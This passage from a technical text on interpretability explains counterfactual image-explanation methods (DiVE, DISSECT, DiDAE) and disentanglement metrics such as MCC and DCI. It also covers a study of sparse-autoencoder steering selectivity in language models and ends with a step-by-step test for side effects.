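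Concept labels give the factors names from the start, and Ross and colleagues' results suggest that even labels for a single property can help. But the labels have to reflect the concepts of the people who will use the explanation. Marconato and colleagues point out that crowd workers can't practically label images for medical diagnosis, which requires expertise. Labels collected from online sources or language models cost less, but they may omit a necessary concept or combine several meanings under one name. As a compromise, Marconato and colleagues suggest training first on general labels and then adjusting the model with a few from the intended user, possibly requesting more only for the least aligned concepts.

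Even accurate labels do not prevent leakage, so the model still needs testing after training. A fixed list of concepts can also leave out the property that matters most. If nobody labelled the printed marker on the X-rays, a concept-based explanation would have no factor for it, but a factor learned without labels might still reveal it.

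## Does changing one learned factor change only one thing?

Even if an encoder's factor responds to only one property, changing that factor can make the decoder change other properties too, so a user has to check the decoded images.

DiVE, DISSECT and DiDAE explain image classifiers with counterfactuals, which are altered copies of an input that the classifier labels differently. The methods separate the possible changes in different ways, and each method's tests leave some side effects unmeasured.

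### DiVE: sparse changes to a penalised code

Many counterfactuals are trivial. For example, a trivial counterfactual for a smile classifier adds a smile, which reveals nothing about the classifier's faults. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiVE to find less obvious changes, such as a new hair colour that also makes the classifier predict a smile.

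DiVE first trains a β-TCVAE without labels. It then encodes an image x as z and uses gradient descent to find several changes to this code, ε_1 to ε_n. Each change gives a new image x̃_i, decoded from z + ε_i. The search minimises the sum of three losses:

- The counterfactual loss is low when the classifier gives x̃_i the desired probability.
- The proximity loss is ‖x − x̃_i‖₁ + γ‖ε_i‖₁. It keeps the image close to the original and favours changes to only a few latent factors.
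- The diversity loss is √(Σ_i≠j cos²(ε_i, ε_j)). It is zero when all the changes are at right angles to one another in the latent space.

Two changes at right angles can still alter the same property, since several latent factors may describe a smile. DiVE therefore also restricts which factors each counterfactual may use. It computes the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y | z) with respect to the latent code z. A large diagonal entry means a small change in that factor strongly affects the classifier's output. The other entries show which factors affect the output together. The most successful version of DiVE uses this matrix to sort the factors into clusters and lets each counterfactual change only one cluster. If the smile factors all fall into one cluster, counterfactuals that use the other clusters have to change something else.

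Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes. To measure side effects, they used a separate network, trained on a larger set of faces, as an "oracle" that recognises the attributes. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but not the oracle's. The table gives results for a classifier of the attribute "young".

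| Method | Attributes changed, on average | Non-trivial counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN method | 3.7 | 5% |
| xGEM+, a search for one change in an autoencoder's code | 6.9 | 19% |
| xGEM+ with a β-TCVAE | 6.7 | 35% |
| DiVE without clusters | 4.8 | 44% |
| DiVE with clusters | 4.6 | 51% |

In the two xGEM+ rows, adding the disentanglement penalty nearly doubled the share of non-trivial counterfactuals but hardly reduced the number of attributes that changed. Even the best version of DiVE changed between four and five attributes at once on average. Some of these may be hard to separate from age, as grey hair is, but the average does not show which attributes changed.

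In another test, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on portraits in which the men smiled and the women did not. Based on the classifier's measured bias, they expected 75% of the counterfactuals that added a smile to also change the person's apparent gender, but only 22% of DiVE's did. For counterfactuals that removed a smile, they expected 67% and found 36%. With an unbiased classifier, the rates were 10% for adding a smile and 7% for removing one, so DiVE detected the bias but greatly underestimated it.

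Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that DiVE relies on a well-disentangled code and would fail to find sparse explanations if the code were heavily entangled. DiVE is also designed to search beyond the most influential factors. This helps developers find faults, but the resulting counterfactuals do not show how much each factor normally matters.

### DISSECT: traversals that another network can tell apart

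*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains its generator from the start to produce several different traversals. The generator takes an image, a traversal number k and a target probability α, and must return an altered image to which the classifier assigns probability α. Raising α from 0 to 1 with the same k produces one complete traversal.

The generator follows the design of Progressive Exaggeration. Its training losses favour realistic images, agreement with the classifier and changes that can be reversed to recover the original. These losses still allow every traversal to make the same change, so DISSECT adds a network called the concept disentangler, which takes the original and altered images and predicts which traversal, k, was used. If it gives the correct traversal probability r, the loss is −log r. The generator and the disentangler both train to reduce this loss,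 which pushes the generator to make each traversal recognisably different.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran three experiments:

- On 3D Shapes, the classifier gave a positive answer if the object was red or the floor was cyan. One of DISSECT's traversals changed the floor to cyan and the other changed the object to red.
- On SynthDerm, a new set of more than 2,600 drawn skin lesions, the classifier separated melanomas from benign lesions. Surgical markings appeared more often beside the melanomas. DISSECT found traversals for asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and the markings.
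- On CelebA, they trained a smile classifier on portraits in which everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe. One traversal mainly made the hair blond, and the other tried to add a fringe without changing the colour.

To measure distinctness, a new network was trained, after the method had finished training, to identify the traversal from a pair of images. The table shows this network's recall, the proportion of cases in which it detected the correct traversal. The comparison model is a version of Progressive Exaggeration that can also produce several traversals.

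| Dataset | Modified Progressive Exaggeration | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 30.3% | 100% |
| SynthDerm | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 15.2% | 96.1% |

These results show that the traversals differ from one another, which is close to what the disentangler trained them to do. Each traversal could still change more than one property. If one added blond hair and glasses while another added a fringe and a hat, the network could identify both perfectly.

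Distinct traversals can also be irrelevant to the classifier. On 3D Shapes, a β-TCVAE modified for this task got a perfect distinctness score too, but the classifier labeled none of the images that were supposed to be positive as positive. Distinctness and influence therefore need separate measurements.

A method that requires every traversal to reverse the classifier's answer sometimes has to change two factors at once. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that under the rule for 3D Shapes, an image with a red object and a cyan floor becomes negative only if both colours change. DISSECT's traversals then alter different combinations of colours.

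The examples above come from inspecting images. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not run a study with human participants, and they say that the method is not guaranteed to produce meaningful concepts or find every bias.

### DiDAE: edits along one direction at a time

The disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) uses an existing foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, as its encoder. Bender and Morik (2026) presented the method at a workshop in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) revised and extended it in October in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*.

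The encoder's weights stay fixed. A dictionary supplies directions v_1, v_2, … in the space of codes, and the coefficient c_k records how far an image lies along direction k. To change the coefficient from c_k to c_k′, DiDAE adds one vector to the code:

z′ = z + (c_k′ − c_k) v_k.

A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then decodes z′. It reuses the noise that would reproduce the original image, so details missing from the code, such as pose and layout, mostly stay the same.

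The dictionary can come from labelled properties, from the directions in which the codes vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder (explained with the next experiment). This choice affects how well the factors are separated. On Square, a synthetic dataset in which a small square varies in position and brightness, the directions of greatest variance separated the square's brightness from the background's. But they mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions, because variance does not determine how to orient those two axes.

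The January version chose the size of an edit by approximating the classifier with a linear score, wᵀz, and reversing the sign of that score. This required a step of

−2wᵀz / (wᵀv_k)

along v_k. If the score is 1 and one unit of v_k changes it by only 0.05, the step is −40 units, probably far outside the data. The October version instead moves the coefficient to the lowest or highest value found in a validation set. That keeps the coefficient within its observed range, although the complete code may still be unlike that of any real image.

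Bender and colleagues also introduced a check on the decoded image. They count a flip as verified only if the real classifier changes its answer and re-encoding the image shows that the intended coefficient moved in the requested direction. In one experiment, they planted water jets as a shortcut in the training data of a classifier that separated fireboats from lifeboats. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped the linear approximation 444 times and the real classifier 109 times, and 92 of those 109 flips passed the check. Another direction, which an automatic labelling program had named "hertfordshire", had 309 flips in the approximation but only four verified ones, so a result computed only on codes would have greatly overstated its influence.

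On three of the October study's six datasets, Bender and colleagues tested whether the counterfactuals could repair a classifier that had learned a shortcut. They expanded the training data with images in which only the shortcut had changed, keeping the original labels. "Gain" is the percentage by which this reduces the classifier's error rate. SCE, the strongest competing method, needs many gradient steps for each image.

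| Dataset | Shortcut | Gain, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Images per second, DiDAE | Images per second, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 77.0 | 90.6 | 47.8 | 0.02 |
| CelebA, blond hair | Sex | 35.5 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 0.02 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Hospital | 35.0 | 22.2 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

DiDAE is much faster and often more useful for repair, but its lead over SCE on Camelyon17 is uncertain because its gain had a standard deviation of 10 across training runs and SCE had only one run.

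A gain in accuracy is indirect evidence about side effects. Bender and colleagues tested for them more directly by tracking the intended property and the shortcut during each edit on Square and CelebA. DiDAE's edits mostly changed one property and left the other alone, while an ordinary diffusion autoencoder's edits changed both on CelebA. This is good evidence about those two properties, but their plot would not show a change in a third.

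Edits of photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, were less selective. One classifier separated freight cars from passenger cars, and its "tracks" direction produced 40 verified flips. But many of these edits rearranged the whole scene, and often no car remained. They still passed verification because it requires only that the intended coefficient move.

The repair experiments also suggest that a property may occupy more than one direction. Removing the shortcut's direction from the codes gave a gain of 53.4 on Square and 22.6 on CelebA, while repairing the same kind of classifier with counterfactuals gave gains of 84.7 and 70.6. Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to foundation models storing the same concept redundantly.

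### What correlation scores can detect

Most disentanglement scores involve no intervention. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, averages each concept's correlation with its best-matching latent factor. For n concepts c_1, …, c_n,

MCC = (1/n) Σ_j max_i |corr(z_i, c_j)|.

Some versions also prevent two concepts from sharing a factor. A score of 1 means every concept has a factor that matches it after shifting and rescaling.

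Correlated concepts can inflate this score. Take the factor that mixes hue and elongation equally, and let the two properties have correlation ρ. The mixed factor's correlation with each of them is

√((1 + ρ)/2),

or 0.71 if they are independent and 0.95 if ρ = 0.8. With the formula above, the mixed code therefore looks better on correlated data, although its factors are as mixed as before. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of mixed codes rose as high as 0.97 when the true factors were correlated.

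The three parts of the DCI score, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, come from a model that predicts each concept from the whole code. Let R_ij be the importance of factor i for predicting concept j, with each concept's importances adding up to 1. Suppose there are four factors and two concepts:

| Factor | Importance for colour | Importance for shape | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
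| z_1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| z_2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| z_3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| z_4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Disentanglement measures whether a factor serves only one concept. The calculation divides each row by its sum to get proportions P_ij, and then computes

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

where K is the number of concepts. For z_3, the proportions are 0.2 and 0.8. Their entropy is 0.72 bits, so D_3 is 0.28. The other factors each serve one concept and score 1, which makes the average 0.82.

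Completeness measures whether a concept depends on only one factor:

C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_M R_ij,

where M is the number of factors. Colour scores 0.32 and shape 0.51, an average of 0.42. Most factors in this code therefore belong to one concept, but each concept is spread over several factors. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions, and a later extension adds explicitness, which is high if a simple predictor is enough.

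DCI's disentanglement score does not account for factors that the code has lost, and Joshi and colleagues found that it also penalised correctly separated factors when they were correlated. More importantly for explanations, neither MCC nor DCI measures the effect of changing a factor.

### High scores, but entangled effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They worked with language models, where they could generate sentences with exact labels for four concepts:

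- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

A set of grammatical rules produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. By default, the concepts varied independently. To make two values correlate, such as positive sentiment and science, Mueller and colleagues included more sentences with both. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1 in the training data but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test data, which prevents the inflation of MCC described above.

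They fed the sentences to two existing language models, Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million weights, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Each layer of these models represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used two tools to look for the concepts in these activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations. Here it was a logistic regression, trained on the concept labels. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It translates the activations h into a list of features f and then reconstructs h from them. In the basic version,

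f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ‖f‖₁, a penalty that makes many features zero for any given input. These features play the same role as the latent factors of a VAE, except that they describe the activations of a language model and not an image.

Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE, including Top-K SAEs, SpADE and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest features. SpADE can represent concepts that a straight boundary does not separate. SSAEs learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

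Probes had clearly higher MCCs than SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were generally the best of the methods that don't use labels, and the MCC of SSAEs stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Each feature was usually specific to one concept, but no single feature captured everything about that concept. For most SAEs, a probe improved little after the first ten or so features, but with the basic version it was still improving between ten and fifty.

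These scores suggest that changing a feature might have too little effect on its concept, but that it should leave the others alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues changed the features, which researchers call steering:

1. For each concept value, such as "science", they found the SAE feature that correlated with it most strongly.
2. They set this feature to five times its highest value in the training data and converted the features back into activations. They also added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the intervention would change the activations.
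3. They ran the rest of the language model and used probes on its last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

Let Δ_ij be the change in concept value j when they steered the feature for i. The selectivity of that feature is

S_i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|,

where the sum covers the values of all the other concepts. For "science", it covers voice, tense and sentiment but not the other domains, which should become less likely. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones combined. The score has no upper limit, and perfect selectivity would be infinite.

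The table gives the mean for each SAE, with the best feature in brackets, at two levels of correlation in the training data.

| Language model | SAE | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Basic | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) |
| | Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) |
| | SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Basic | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| | Top-K | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
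| | SSAE | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The intended effect makes up only 20% of the total change at a selectivity of 0.25, and 46% at 0.84, the highest mean. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on mean selectivity, which rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. The features did raise their intended concepts, but most of the total change was in other concepts.

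The score is stricter than it may appear because the sum contains seven to nine other values. With nine, a selectivity of 0.84 means that the average side effect is only 13% as large as the intended effect, and a selectivity of 0.25 means that it is 44% as large. A shift from present to past tense also counts twice, once for each tense. Scores from studies with different numbers of concepts are therefore not comparable.

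Mueller and colleagues tested whether interactions between features could explain side effects. They steered two features together and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The two agreed almost exactly. For science and positive sentiment, the separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the joint effect, for every SAE in the table and at both levels of correlation.

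Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose the "science" feature adds 2 to the log-odds of science and 1 to those of positive sentiment, while the "positive" feature does the reverse. Steering both adds 3 to each, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects, but each feature changes both concepts. In the XOR example, by contrast, the effect depends entirely on the interaction.

One likely reason for the gap between correlation and steering is that an SAE detects a feature with its encoder's weights but changes the activations with its decoder's, and these can differ. Mueller and colleagues also cite a finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the output. The effects were larger, but selectivity fell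 slightly.

Probe errors probably don't explain the result, since each probe identified its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others. But Mueller and colleagues checked the probes on ordinary activations, and setting a feature to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike any the probes were trained or tested on. Smaller changes could be more selective.

The experiment covers only four categorical concepts in artificial sentences. It studies language models, not image classifiers, so its numbers do not apply to DiVE, DISSECT or DiDAE. It does show that high disentanglement scores can coexist with large side effects, even when the concepts are simple and the labels are perfect. An image decoder could have the same problem, and a score computed only from the encoder would miss it.

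### A test for side effects

A user can check a factor-wise explanation by combining parts of these experiments. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' replacement test measures how changing one factor affects the classifier, and the procedure below also measures what else that change affects.

1. Encode a sample of real inputs and choose one factor. Move it between two common values, such as its 10th and 90th percentiles, while the other factors stay fixed. Decode both versions. Comparing them with each other, and not with the original image, prevents reconstruction errors from looking like effects of the factor.
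2. Run the classifier on both versions and record the change for every input. An average alone could hide a factor that raises the output for some images and lowers it for others.
3. Measure every known concept in the same pairs of images, using separate classifiers trained on other data if possible. First check that each of these classifiers recognises its own concept and ignores the rest. Then calculate selectivity, but report the individual effects too, because the score depends on how many concepts the list contains.
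4. Check that the outputs are plausible data. Look at a random selection, and test whether a new classifier can tell the edited images from unedited reconstructions. Encode the edited images again and examine all the factors, not just the one that was supposed to move.
5. Change pairs of factors together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. A large difference means that a chart with one bar per factor leaves out an interaction.
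6. Train the generative model again with several random seeds and repeat the test, since disentanglement can vary greatly between runs. Match the factors by the concepts they change, because their order is arbitrary.

Running the procedure on a classifier with a known, planted bias is also useful, because DiVE's results on the biased smile classifier show that a method can detect a bias and still report less than a third of its true size.

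If the side effects are measurable and additive, they do not have to ruin the explanation. Suppose one factor raises greyness by 2 units and age by 0.5, and the classifier's score rises by 0.4. Another factor raises greyness by 0.5 and age by 2, and the score rises by 0.1. If the score depends linearly on the two concepts, with effects g and a per unit, then

2g + 0.5a = 0.4 and 0.5g + 2a = 0.1.

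The solution is g = 0.2 and a = 0, so the classifier responds to greyness and not to age, even though neither factor changes only greyness. The calculation fails if the factors also change something that nobody measured. If both made the skin more wrinkled, the effect of the wrinkles would be included in g or a.
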